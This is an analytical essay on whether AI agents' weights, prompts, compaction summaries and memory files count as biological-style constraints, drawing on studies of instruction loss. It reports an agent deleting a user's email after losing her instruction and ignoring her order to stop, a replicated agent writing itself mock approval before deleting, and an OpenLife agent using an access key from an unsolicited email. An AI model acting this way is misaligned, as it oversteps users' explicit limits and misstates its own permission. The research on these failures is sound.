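In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told. According to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In the real one, the agent began deleting mail and continued after Yue told it to stop, until Yue ran to the computer to end it. Yue wrote in a post, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), that the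 real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This is Yue's diagnosis, and there may have been other causes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying they had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions they could find in the agent's files, but did not know whether any remained.

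Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 460 emails. In 20 runs, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. They then continued from each of the 20 summaries five times, using a different phrase such as "keep going" each time and never giving permission to delete. The agent deleted mail in 30 of these 100 continuations. Fifteen summaries had left out the rule, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 continuations from those (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) from the five summaries that kept it. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only five summaries.

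They also reran the continuations from the same summaries and mailbox state, but with the rule restated in the first message. The number of continuations with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Because only the rule differed, this comparison is the best evidence that its absence caused many of the deletions. Having the rule in the text didn't always prevent them, however. In one of the 13, the agent wrote itself a statement resembling approval and then deleted an email.

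In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations, compacted the conversations and asked the model to choose between an action that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. They defined *effective retention* as

ER = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₂ − c₀)

where c₁ is the share of obedient choices after compaction, c₀ the share when the conversation never contained the rule, and c₂ the share when the rule comes straight after the summary. This is the comparison that the first condition calls for, because c₀ measures what the model does without C. ER is 1 if the rule keeps all its influence and 0 if it loses it. The summaries kept only 17 per cent of the rules on average, and the model then chose the obedient action about 54 per cent of the time, little better than tossing a coin. With the rule straight after the summary, the figure was between 94 and 98 per cent.

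Most of those summaries came from fairly small open models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models on long programming jobs. In one set of jobs, the agent had to rebuild an existing program without copying it, going online or basing its code on the original. The user stated these three rules once, in the first message. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, because losses carried over from each summary to the next. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

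Compaction also removes some kinds of instruction more often than others. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the job. An agent can also work out much of what it was building from the files it has already written, but those files may not show the rules about how to work. This pattern differs from the one Gamage reports, because the loss isn't limited to prohibitions.

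The separation ratio of a rule that appears only in the conversation therefore depends on how often compaction changes or removes it. When Salle and colleagues set compaction to start at 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per job on average. If every compaction altered the rule, its ratio over the whole job would be between 1/28 and 1/15. The rule would still constrain each decoding step while its wording remained in the text. It would also constrain each inference run, because the harness waits for a reply to finish before it compacts.

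### Copies that keep a prompt in force

In OpenCode, the harness that Salle and colleagues used, each compaction starts a fresh context with the system prompt and the summary. A rule in the system prompt therefore remains even if the summary omits it. The user's first message isn't carried over separately, so the three rules in it were at risk of being lost.

Even without compaction, the harness normally replaces the prompt for each inference run, because the model doesn't carry the text over from the previous one. The system prompt seems to last for a whole session because the harness keeps inserting identical copies, but each copy constrains only one run.

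The system prompt can still count as a constraint on the session if "system prompt" means the series of copies, much as a population of enzyme molecules counts as a constraint although the cell keeps replacing its members. The series depends on a fast process, since making a copy takes a moment and the session may last for hours. The copies all have the same words because the harness takes them from a stored original, whereas the weights change from one version to the next during training. An edit to the original changes every later copy.

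A harness can protect a user's rules in the same way. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, pick out any lasting rules and add them to a separate list, which the harness placed after every summary. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the rules, and the agent chose the action that followed the rules 93 to 96 per cent of the time.

Copying a rule can also help when it is still in the text but models have become less likely to follow it. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, but did not test this. When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after a failure, the models recovered fully in about 49 of the 79 cases.

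Copying by itself preserves the wording of a rule whether or not the user still wants it. Zhu and Yuan tested what happens when a user changes a rule but the software keeps inserting the old one. The models followed the outdated rule in 74 per cent of cases, and in none once the list of rules was up to date.

Yue's instruction existed only in the conversation. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent afterwards wrote it into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction.

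## Does an agent's stored memory stay fixed long enough to be a constraint?

A rule in MEMORY.md survives compaction, but the file can change. Users edit such files, and an agent may rewrite its notes during the job they are meant to guide. Whether a memory store meets Montévil and Mossio's second condition therefore depends on when a user or agent writes to it and when the model reads it.

### From the disk to the context window

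Claude Code loads some notes at the start of a session and leaves others on disk until the model requests them. Codex and GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, also load instruction files at the start, according to *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025). *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose context keeps growing, supports on-demand notes with tools that let the model create, read, update and delete memory files across conversations. The model controls both when it reads these files and when it writes them.

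Either way, the model works from a copy. Suppose the harness loads a CLAUDE.md file that gives a command for running the project's tests. Half an hour later, the assistant finds that the command is out of date and corrects the file. The old line is still in the context window and still constrains each decoding step, although the context now also contains a record of the correction. The new line replaces it only when the harness next loads the file, at the start of another session or after a compaction.

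As with program code, the stored file constrains the loading, and the loaded copy constrains the decoding steps. For the file to constrain a longer process, such as a whole job, its relevant content has to be the same at every read that matters to the job. If the harness reads the file once at the start, later edits make no difference. If the model reads it twice and someone changes the relevant content in between, each read gets an intact version, but no single version constrains the whole job. If a program reads the file while another is still writing it, the program can get a mixture of old and new text, in which case the file doesn't constrain even that one read.

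The timing of changes can matter more than their frequency. If an agent updates its notes once after every task, the notes stay the same throughout each task. Their separation ratio for a task is still about 1, which seems to rule them out as a constraint. Weights updated equally often during training could change in the middle of a text. The separation ratio doesn't account for this difference, so for a memory store we also need to know when updates happen.

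### How often do people change instruction files?

Instruction files are the easiest memory to study, because developers usually keep them under version control, which dates every saved set of changes (a *commit*). Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues traced the histories of 155 AGENTS.md files, a format that Codex and several other assistants read, in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025). Half of the files had never changed, and another 23 per cent had changed once. Only ten had at least ten commits. One of these changed 49 times in 19 days, or about every nine hours, and another changed 11 times in 148 days, or about every two weeks.

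Larger studies found somewhat more activity. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of instruction files had never changed. Among the 2,303 files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined, between 59 and 67 per cent had more than one commit, depending on the format. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of two recorded changes across 448 files, and 40.4 per cent of those files had only one. Its records cover changes that coding agents proposed, so they miss edits that people made directly. Many of the files in these studies were young, and Ghimire and Damian could follow the typical file for only 67 days.

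Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also measured the time between one change and the next. The table divides their medians by the length of three processes.

| File | Median time between changes | Ratio for a 26-minute output | Ratio for a five-hour job | Ratio for a week-long project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 22.3 hours | 51 | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| CLAUDE.md | 23.8 hours | 55 | 4.8 | 0.14 |
| Copilot instructions | 68.0 hours | 157 | 14 | 0.40 |

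These ratios are probably too low for a typical file. The busiest files dominate the median, because a file with 50 commits contributes 49 intervals and a file that never changes contributes none. Changes also come in bursts, which makes the average interval longer than the median. An instruction file usually stays the same for a whole inference run and often for a whole job, but an active one changes within a week.

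It may be better to test individual lines than the whole file, because only the line that guides a process has to be conserved while the process runs. When Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 of the changes, 66 added instructions, 32 altered existing ones, and at most 19 deleted any. The median change to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, and for every format the median change deleted fewer than 15 words. Most edits therefore leave most lines unchanged.

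Data from Ghimire and Damian give an estimate of how long a single line lasts. The two researchers followed 44,732 statements about where a file or folder is, all correct when written. Over a median of 1.7 months, 87 per cent stayed in place and remained correct. Developers or their agents removed or corrected 5,482. Dividing the statements' combined follow-up time by 5,482 gives roughly one change per statement every 21 months, though nobody has yet followed a statement for that long. For a week-long project, the separation ratio of a single line would then be about 90, compared with 0.14 for a busy CLAUDE.md file as a whole.

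A line can pass the conservation test and still be wrong. In 1,151 cases, the file or folder described by a statement disappeared while the statement was still there. People or agents fixed 61 per cent of these statements, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The other 445 were still in place at the end of the study, a median of 59 days after they had stopped being true. An assistant that loads such a line may look for a folder that no longer exists. An inaccurate line is still a constraint, because the definition only requires it to affect the process and stay unchanged.

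The fixes in the same commit also show that people and agents often write to memory during a job. Shanto and colleagues found that 65 per cent of updates to CLAUDE.md were planned changes made alongside code changes. In such a job, the file changes after the harness loads it, so the loaded copy may constrain the whole job even though the file doesn't.

The instructions can also change without anyone editing them. Dawarich, an open-source program for tracking one's location history, has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. According to Shanto and colleagues, AGENTS.md specifies the tool Prettier for checking the format of JavaScript code, while CLAUDE.md specifies Biome. A developer who switches from Codex to Claude Code halfway through a job therefore changes the constraint, because the harness reads a different file. They compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects with more than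 one instruction-file format and found that 16 per cent of the pairs gave guidance that would lead to different behaviour.

Whether an instruction file has causal power depends on which result one measures. In the research that Ghimire and Damian summarise, one study found that AGENTS.md files shortened agents' running time and output, while others found that the files raised costs with little or no improvement in how often agents completed their tasks. An instruction file can easily make a difference if B is the text of a run, but the difference may be too small to count if B is only whether the task succeeds.

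### A note that takes a second to write

The median addition to CLAUDE.md is 57 words, or about 75 tokens. At 65 tokens per second, a model can write that in just over a second, and the note may then stay in force for weeks. This looks like fast dependence, in which making a constraint takes less time than the process it channels.

To apply the definition, let C₁ be the note. The process that produces it fills an empty place in the file with 57 words. The model's weights and the harness's file-writing tool channel this process and remain unchanged afterwards, so either can be C₂. The time scale of the note's production, τd, is about one second.

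Its other time scale, τs, is not simply the number of weeks for which the agent obeys it. As with lactase, τ is the time the process needs to have its effect once, however often it recurs. A note about the test command might guide a one-hour session every day for six weeks, but its τs is one hour. Only a process that itself takes weeks would have a τs of weeks. Ghimire and Damian list a possible case, a project whose instruction file told assistants not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the developers were removing it. When someone wrote the rule, 132 imports in the code broke it, and by the end of the study 74 did. (The developers might have removed the others without the rule, so the decline doesn't prove that it had causal power.)

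| Process that the note channels | τs | τd | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decoding step | 15 milliseconds | about 1 second | slow |
| A session | 1 hour | about 1 second | fast |
| The removal of a library from a project | weeks | about 1 second | fast |

A note that is written quickly and followed for weeks is therefore a case of fast dependence, whether we take it to guide many sessions or one long project. But the same note is a case of slow dependence relative to a single decoding step.

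Unlike the biological examples of fast dependence, an agent's notes need no upkeep to stay the same. Loaiza and colleagues describe a fast constraint as needing constant replication to look the same at a slower time scale. If a cell stopped making alkaline phosphatase, for example, the supply would run down while the bone was still mineralising. A note on a disk can last for weeks without anyone writing to it again, and the risk is that further writing will change it.

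### Notes that vanished in a single rewrite

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, report a case from their test of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps notes on what has worked and rewrites them as it goes from task to task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a test in which an agent uses simulated everyday software such as email. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent achieved without any notes.

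Compared with having no notes, the long notes raised the agent's accuracy by 3 points and the short notes left after the collapse lowered it by 6.6, so the short notes still affected the agent.

Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse* and attribute it to asking a model to rewrite everything at each step. As in compaction, the old notes are the material for the rewrite and the new notes are its product. A line survives only if the model writes it out again, even if it has already survived sixty rewrites. Long notes are also harder to preserve, since at 65 tokens per second a model would need nearly five minutes to copy out 18,282 tokens but two seconds to write 122.

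Their remedy, called ACE, divides the notes into short items. Each item has an identifier, a piece of advice, and counters for how often the advice helped or did harm. After a task, the system goes through three steps:

1. A model reviews what happened and draws lessons from it.
2. A model turns these lessons into a few new or corrected items.
3. An ordinary program merges them into the notes, adding items with new identifiers at the end and updating existing items where they stand.

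No model has to reproduce the unchanged items. The counters may change after every task without altering the advice. A separate step removes items that closely resemble others, so an item can still disappear, but one bad edit can no longer erase the whole collection.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of learning during use, the agent finishes each task with the current notes before ACE updates them, so the notes stay fixed during each task. On AppWorld, the average score was 42.4 per cent without notes, 51.9 with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 59.5 with ACE. Small edits also saved time and money. On a test with financial documents, ACE took an hour and a half and $2.90 to adapt its notes, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 18 hours and $17.70. ACE also differs from Dynamic Cheatsheet in other ways, including its separate review step, so the small edits may not explain all of the improvement in accuracy.

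Protecting notes from loss also preserves bad ones. When ACE had no correct answers to learn from, accuracy on the same financial test was 67.3 per cent with notes, compared with 70.7 per cent without them. Zhang and colleagues explain that without reliable feedback, misleading signals can pollute the notes. A useful store therefore has to keep most items unchanged during a task and let the agent correct any of them afterwards.

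### Six agents that rewrote their own files

The most extensive test of rewritable memory so far is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), an artificial life experiment that ran six agents on the open internet to find out whether they could keep themselves going without an assigned task. The paper covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, and the agents were still running when it was written. The agents, named sami, liv, nyx, uro, me and ne, wrote essays, composed music, built websites and tried to earn money. Two ran on Claude models, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on a local Gemma model.

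OpenLife builds on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Yue's email. The model is stateless, which means that it keeps nothing from one session to the next. A scheduler wakes each agent at set intervals, and the harness then inserts the files that tell the model who it is and how to act. Everything that carries over from earlier wakings has to come from storage, which has three layers:

- The lowest is a graph, a network of short statements joined by links such as "caused" or "motivated". A model judges from their meaning whether two statements belong together and how strongly.
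- The middle layer collects parts of this graph into experiences, each pairing an action with its outcome, and into causal patterns that several observations support.
- At the top are files that the agent writes for itself. POLICY describes how to act, while SOUL and IDENTITY describe who the agent is.

After about ten weeks, the main connected part of sami's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links, an average of one new link every ten minutes, not counting links the software had re-weighted or removed. To retrieve something from the graph for the model, an ordinary program follows the links and returns a selection. In a small comparison with twelve questions, this method gave the most relevant answers and used about 720 tokens per question, compared with about 20,000 for a method that showed the model an index of the whole memory.

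At first, the scheduler woke the agents every five minutes. Each waking cost a few cents, and sami spent most of its daily budget on dozens of overnight wakings in which it only went back to sleep. Masumori and colleagues lengthened the interval and later let the agents change it. After the first adjustment, sami chose its name and rewrote SOUL around a message for its next waking, which began, "To the next self who wakes up: good morning."

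The three layers give different results because they change on different schedules. López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend that anyone testing for closure first state the phenomenon and time period in question, and doing the same helps here.

| Layer | When the model gets it | When it changes | Longest process it clearly constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | On demand | At any time, through background programs | One lookup |
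| Experiences and causal patterns | On demand | As evidence builds up | One lookup, and often longer |
| POLICY, SOUL and IDENTITY | At each waking | When the agent or a background program revises them | One waking, through the loaded copy |

The graph is the least stable because background programs update it even while the agent is idle. If a lookup takes a second and a new link appears every ten minutes, the separation ratio for a single lookup is about 600. Over an hour of activity, the ratio falls to 1/6, so two lookups in that hour may search different graphs. But most new links will be irrelevant to a given question, and a particular statement can stay the same for much longer than the graph as a whole.

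The middle layer should change more slowly, since it adds a causal pattern only after several observations support that pattern. OpenLife also gives the model a description of how the world works, called MODEL. It has a similar purpose to POLICY, but it is a live view of the causal patterns rather than a separate file. It changes as soon as they do, so it can't be more stable than they are.

The POLICY, SOUL and IDENTITY files pass the test most clearly. The harness inserts them when the agent wakes, so a rewrite takes effect at the next waking. A background program slows POLICY further by proposing only changes that recur across several episodes. But no single version of SOUL constrained sami for all twelve weeks, because sami replaced it. The successive versions resemble checkpoints of a model in training, not copies of a system prompt, which all come from one unchanging original. Masumori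 and colleagues describe the arrangement as a limited loop in which an agent reconstructs itself, but do not claim that it amounts to closure.

Some memories in OpenLife were useful because they could change between uses. The agent liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards, the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact. A trust level can constrain how an agent handles a message if it stays fixed while the agent deals with that message. It then has to be open to revision, or a contact who turned out to be dishonest would keep a good rating.

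The files could affect an agent only as long as someone paid to run it. OpenLife charged each model call to a budget, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to continue before it ran out. From 9 May, Masumori and colleagues gave them an allowance of $15 a day. No agent earned any money by itself until the twelfth or thirteenth week, when a stranger bought a book of sami's essays for $5. People also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents had asked for. Without that help, the files might have stayed on the disk unchanged, but like the weights of a retired model, they would no longer have affected any text.

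It is harder to tell how much the files affected what the agents did. The agents' self-directed writing became easier to tell apart between early April and mid-May, as one would expect if their memories were making them diverge. Their different underlying models could explain a constant difference between them, but not so easily a growing one. However, their messages on the chat service Discord remained almost indistinguishable.

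However, the researchers were changing the system at the same time. In late April they removed OpenClaw's instruction that the agent has no goals of its own and should not pursue self-preservation. They told the agents they were artificial life living in the real world, and relabelled the transcripts so that "Assistant" and "User" became "Self" and "Other". They also merged each agent's separate conversations into one record, and kept adding background programs, sensors and tools. The agents could also learn about the experiment, and sometimes discussed it. Unprompted activity rose steeply after the April changes, and Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the agents' own development from the new framing. One could measure what the files contributed by giving sami's files to uro, which ran on the same model, and seeing whether uro began to write like sami.

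## Can software have constraints, or only the hardware that runs it?

The tests so far have treated weights, program code, prompts and notes as able to channel a process. But Montévil and Mossio wrote their theory for flows of matter and energy. A critic can object that tokens are symbols and weights are numbers, and that numbers don't channel anything.

The critic can say that only circuits can be constraints, because they channel the electric charge that moves through them. "The weights" describes the state of some memory chips, and "the next token" describes a result that somebody reads off a screen. These descriptions don't channel the charge, just as a road map describes the roads but doesn't guide the cars. If this is right, software is just a way of talking about hardware, and a diagram of how prompts, notes and weights depend on one another shows relations between descriptions.

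### The same circuits with different weights

Suppose we load different models onto two identical machines. Given the same prompt, the machines produce different texts. The difference comes from the patterns of charge in their memory chips, since their circuits have the same layout. These patterns are physical and affect where charge flows next, so they have causal power.

*Rhythms of Memory and Bits on Edge* (2011) argues that symbols are always physical, whether as ink on paper or as voltages in a computer's memory. Its main example is the flip-flop, a small circuit that recognises a binary symbol in an incoming signal and records it in the same act. A number stored in a chip is a state of that chip, so other circuits can respond to it, whereas a number as a mathematical object can't control anything.

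A bit is a convenient summary of what a great many electrons are doing, and an inclined plane is likewise a summary of what its atoms are doing. Pattee describes how physicists extended Newton's laws from single points to solid bodies by treating a body as many points held together by fixed forces that do no work, which removed most of the variables from the equations. The plane's rigid surface is a simplification of this kind, since its atoms never stop vibrating. If being a simplification ruled out bits as constraints, it would also rule out planes, vessels and enzymes.

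The answer "only the hardware" is therefore correct if the hardware includes the contents of its memory, but then it also includes the loaded software. The critic could still argue that the theory doesn't apply because of how software relates to its hardware.

### Does separating software from hardware disqualify it?

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that language models only mimic agency, the ability of organisms to set and pursue their own goals. The argument rests on three differences between organisms and algorithms:

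- Organisms make themselves, and their first goal is to stay alive. An algorithm gets its instructions and goals from people.
- An organism's "software" and "hardware" produce each other. Genes specify enzymes, and enzymes are part of the machinery that reads and copies genes. Engineers design computers to keep programs separate from the details of the machine, so that one machine can run many programs.
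- Organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm lives in a small world that consists of its code, its data and its computing environment, all precisely specified.

The second difference matters most here. A gene specifies the order of amino acids in a protein, but Jaeger points out that the protein also has to fold, and folding depends on conditions that the whole cell maintains and the genome doesn't encode. A computer program doesn't make the processor that runs it. It affects the outside world only through its users or through devices that somebody else supplied.

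Software is separate from hardware only in the sense that many different machines can run the same program. The program still needs a machine, although Jaeger calls running a simulation on a computer an almost "physics-free" activity. Jaeger accepts that a running algorithm is a mechanism, made up of causes and effects between locatable parts, and that a machine's functions usually map straightforwardly onto its physical parts. The test for constraints requires nothing more. The separation even helps software meet the test, because the ordinary working of the hardware leaves the program unchanged, as the conservation condition requires.

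According to Jaeger, an algorithm's instructions and computing environment also stay fixed, whereas an organism keeps building its own constraints. This contrast is less convincing for agents because, as Jaeger explains, modern computers store programs in the same kind of memory as data, so a program can overwrite its own instructions. OpenLife's agents rewrote their own identity files, and a coding assistant can edit its own harness. Jaeger also concedes that algorithms can emulate the circular organisation of a cell, for example in formal systems whose operations can change the program's rules. He claims that the AI methods in use when the paper appeared weren't built on such principles, but most of the agents discussed here came later.

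The point about the processor still holds, because nothing an agent writes becomes a chip. This limits how much of itself an agent could maintain, but a file can still be a constraint, as an inclined plane is.

Jaeger also concludes that systems of this kind won't achieve general intelligence. That is a separate question, because a system could perform well at any task without making its own parts, and bacteria make their own parts without having general intelligence.

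### Can an algorithm describe closure?

Rubin and colleagues argue that no algorithmic description can exhaust organisational closure. By "non-computable" they don't mean that a computer would be too slow or that simulation is impossible. They mean that a rule-following procedure, in which each state determines the next, can't fully capture how a living system produces the conditions for its own existence. They distinguish three claims:

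| Claim about a system | Consequence if true |
|---|---|
| No algorithm can generate its behaviour | Simulation may fail in principle |
| No finite formal system can capture it completely | A complete theory of it is impossible |
| Treating it as symbol processing doesn't explain it | A model may predict its behaviour but leave meaning and autonomy unexplained |

They link the first two claims to Rosen, and the third to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described life as self-production.

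For the first claim, they appeal to the halting problem. No single algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues published a computable model of Rosen's closure. Rubin and colleagues reply that the model is computable only if a computation can run forever. If every computation has to finish, they argue, something must verify in finite time that all the causal loops close. They say that the question of whether the loops close maps onto whether a program halts, and is therefore undecidable.

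The mapping seems to run the wrong way. To prove a question undecidable, one has to show that answering it would solve the halting problem. Turning the question into one about halting doesn't show that it is hard. For example, we can turn the question of whether 91 is prime into one about halting by writing a program that stops if 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself, and otherwise runs forever. But the question is easy to answer, because 91 is 7 × 13.

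A question can also be undecidable in general but easy in particular cases. Montévil and Mossio's example has five constraints, so there are at most 20 direct dependences of one on another. Given a list of the actual ones, a program could find the closed set of three almost instantly. Establishing which dependences exist is the difficult part and takes experiments.

Requiring every computation to halt would also make much ordinary software non-computable. Web servers and programs that wait for an agent's next message are meant to run indefinitely. The requirement therefore doesn't separate organisms from software. Rubin and colleagues write that Rosen's claim holds if and only if computability requires halting, and that computer scientists widely accept the definition that doesn't require it. They call their conclusions provisional.

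They also cite protein folding. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relies on databases of experimentally determined shapes, and its predictions don't match the real shapes perfectly. But weather forecasts also rely on past data and make errors, and this doesn't show that the weather is non-algorithmic.

Their argument is stronger where it distinguishes describing a thing from producing it. A simulated cell, for example, makes no real protein. Rubin and colleagues report that Rosen raised a related objection to the mathematician John von Neumann's model of a self-reproducing machine. Rosen held that von Neumann had confused a universal computer, which can carry out any computation, with a universal constructor, which can build things.

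The complete text of a program, once it is stored, is a program that a computer can run, whereas a complete design for a chip is not a chip. When Codex applies its patch to main.py, the file changes. An agent can therefore produce files, but not hardware, by computing.

Rubin and colleagues also have an argument against language models that doesn't depend on computability. They acknowledge that today's systems use tools, keep memories and learn by reinforcement, but they hold that these loops only repeat information flows, policy updates and state transitions, and don't regenerate the constraints that make the loops possible. The contrast between these processes and constraints is less sharp than it looks, because a policy update changes the weights, which constrain each decoding step. Whether the agent system itself produces the new weights depends on how the system is organised, and the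 halting problem doesn't help to answer that question.

### Does the material matter?

López-Díaz and Gershenson call their framework "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding". On their account, a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had its own standards of success and failure, and acted in anticipation of the future. They think nobody can build such a system yet, but they don't rule it out in principle. A language model alone fails their test because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply or training. It could become part of a larger system that passed, but then the agent would be the whole system.

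López-Díaz and Gershenson allow a system to be made of any suitable material, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks it must have the chemistry of living cells. But they still require the larger system to regenerate its constraints materially, so it does need some material.

Pattee's distinction between symbols and dynamics clarifies where stored code and weights fit. The laws of physics are *rate-dependent* because they describe how fast things change, and they contain no memory. Genetic symbols are *rate-independent* because a gene specifies the same amino acid sequence whether the cell reads it quickly or slowly, although the chemistry of reading it happens at a definite speed. Measurement turns a physical state into a symbol in memory, and control turns a stored symbol back into a physical state.

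Weights fit this description well. On a processor half as fast, each decoding step takes twice as long, but the weights still specify the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. The harness measures when it records a test result as text, and it exercises control when it runs a command the model has written. Speed can still matter elsewhere in the system. If a tool stops waiting after 30 seconds, an answer that takes 40 has no effect on it.

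López-Díaz and Gershenson connect this distinction with Montévil and Mossio's time scales. A structure can act as a rate-independent symbol only if it changes much more slowly than the dynamics it regulates. It also needs an interpreter that responds to differences between symbols, and the system must produce or maintain that interpreter. For weights, the interpreter is the inference software and the processor. An ordinary model server therefore meets the first two requirements, but the model doesn't make its own interpreter, whereas a cell's genes help make the machinery that reads them.

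Pattee would not accept rate-independence as a reason to ignore physics. The same paper criticises physics-free models of life, such as Tierra, a program in which short pieces of code copy themselves. These models treat the essential properties of life as abstract relations that could hold in any physical form, so they can't explain what physically distinguishes living things from lifeless ones. We should therefore also look at how a computer physically stores the weights.

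### Weights stored as leaking charge

While a model is running, its weights are usually in dynamic memory, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so a refresh circuit regularly reads every cell and restores its charge. The time between refreshes depends on the chip and its temperature. We will assume 64 milliseconds, a common design value.

The memory refresh interval is close to the length of a decoding step. At 15 milliseconds per step, about four steps fit between one refresh and the next. A very large model may need half a second per step, during which the circuit refreshes every cell seven or eight times. If each refresh counted as a relevant change, the separation ratio would be about 4 for the faster model and 0.13 for the very large one, whose weights would fail the conservation test for even a single step.

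Whether a refresh is a relevant change depends on how we describe the cell. Suppose a full cell has a charge of 1, the reading circuit registers any charge above 0.5 as a binary 1, and the charge decays as exp(−t/τ), with τ = 200 milliseconds (these numbers are invented). After 64 milliseconds, the charge has fallen to 0.73, and the refresh restores it to 1. Without a refresh, the charge would reach 0.5 after about 139 milliseconds, and the bit would be lost.

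| What we describe | During a 15-millisecond step | During a half-second step | Conserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual electrons | Some leave the cell | Many leave and others replace them | No |
| The amount of charge | Falls by about 7%, unless a refresh intervenes | Falls and recovers seven or eight times | Roughly in the short step, only on average in the long one |
| The bit | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Yes |

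*Shortcuts to Thermodynamic Computing* (2018) expresses the relation between these levels mathematically. Let x be the exact physical state of the memory and c the rule that assigns it to a memory state, y = c(x). Many physical states belong to the same memory state. The bit is conserved if c(x) is the same after the step as before it, even if x has changed.

The paper notes that there are many ways to group physical states into memory states. The choice of level isn't arbitrary, though, because a constraint has to conserve only the features that make a difference to the process, and the reading circuit determines which ones do. The relevant feature is the bit, because the circuit gives the same output for a charge of 0.73 as for a charge of 1, so the next token can't depend on that difference.

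Montévil and Mossio don't include the level of description in their definition, but they allow in a footnote that conservation might sometimes appear at only some levels, which they say would be "strong" emergence. Memory cells seem to be a fairly undramatic case of this. The charge completely determines the bit, and the bit stays the same because a range of charges counts as a 1. Rubin and colleagues observe that doubts about whether an artificial system is closed often return when the analysis moves to another level. Anyone who says that weights are conserved should therefore specify the level.

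### Is the stored pattern conserved or only replaced?

The refresh also seems to conflict with the rule that excluded ATP, since it is a process that restores charge the memory cell has lost. The cell loses charge in two ways, and the rule applies differently to each.

Reading a memory cell drains its charge into the reading circuit, which writes the value back as part of the same operation. The decoding step takes charge from the cell, but the circuit restores it long before the step ends, so the loss is as harmless as an enzyme's temporary changes.

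Leakage happens whether or not the model is generating text, so the decoding step doesn't cause it and the ATP rule doesn't apply. Leakage is like the gradual decay of an enzyme, and the refresh is like a living cell's work in replacing it. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the stored pattern depends on the refresh circuit, which channels the process that restores it. For a long output this is fast dependence, since refreshing a memory cell takes far less time than writing the text. With the invented numbers, a model that took 15 milliseconds per step would lose its weights during the tenth step if the refresh circuit stopped.

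The model's output is the same whether the last refresh was one millisecond ago or sixty. That would be hard to explain if the constraint were the charge itself, which the refresh only replenishes.

### Many copies of the same weights

Jaeger contrasts organisms, which have to work to stay alive, with algorithms, which can be stored, erased and reloaded any number of times without affecting how they perform. A provider can load the same checkpoint onto many machines. If one fails, the others keep running, and a replacement can load the weights from the stored file. If ten machines each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, all ten would fail with a probability of one in 10²⁰.

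"The weights" can mean one loaded copy or the pattern that all the copies share. Only the copy a run uses constrains that run, since a copy in Frankfurt has no effect on a decoding step in Tokyo. If the Tokyo machine loses its copy, the run there stops unless another machine takes over the text. The pattern survives in the other copies.

Montévil and Mossio contrast organisms, whose parts depend on the whole for their existence, with artefacts. They note that a computer's components don't disintegrate when somebody takes it apart. This is true of its chips and the files on its disk, but not of model weights in dynamic memory. If a technician removes a memory module from a running server, the charge leaks away and the weights stored there are soon lost. In this respect, a loaded copy of the weights is more like a part of an organism than a computer chip.

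López-Díaz and Gershenson call living constraints precarious because they work only for a limited time and other processes have to regenerate them before they fail. Loaded weights are precarious in this sense, and keeping them in memory takes a constant supply of energy. But the memory's refresh circuit would maintain a photograph or a block of random numbers in the same way, and it keeps running when the model is idle. A model that stops generating text therefore keeps its weights for as long as the power stays on, unlike a heart, which soon loses its own tissue if it stops pumping.

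## Does the separation of time scales hold across a whole agent system?

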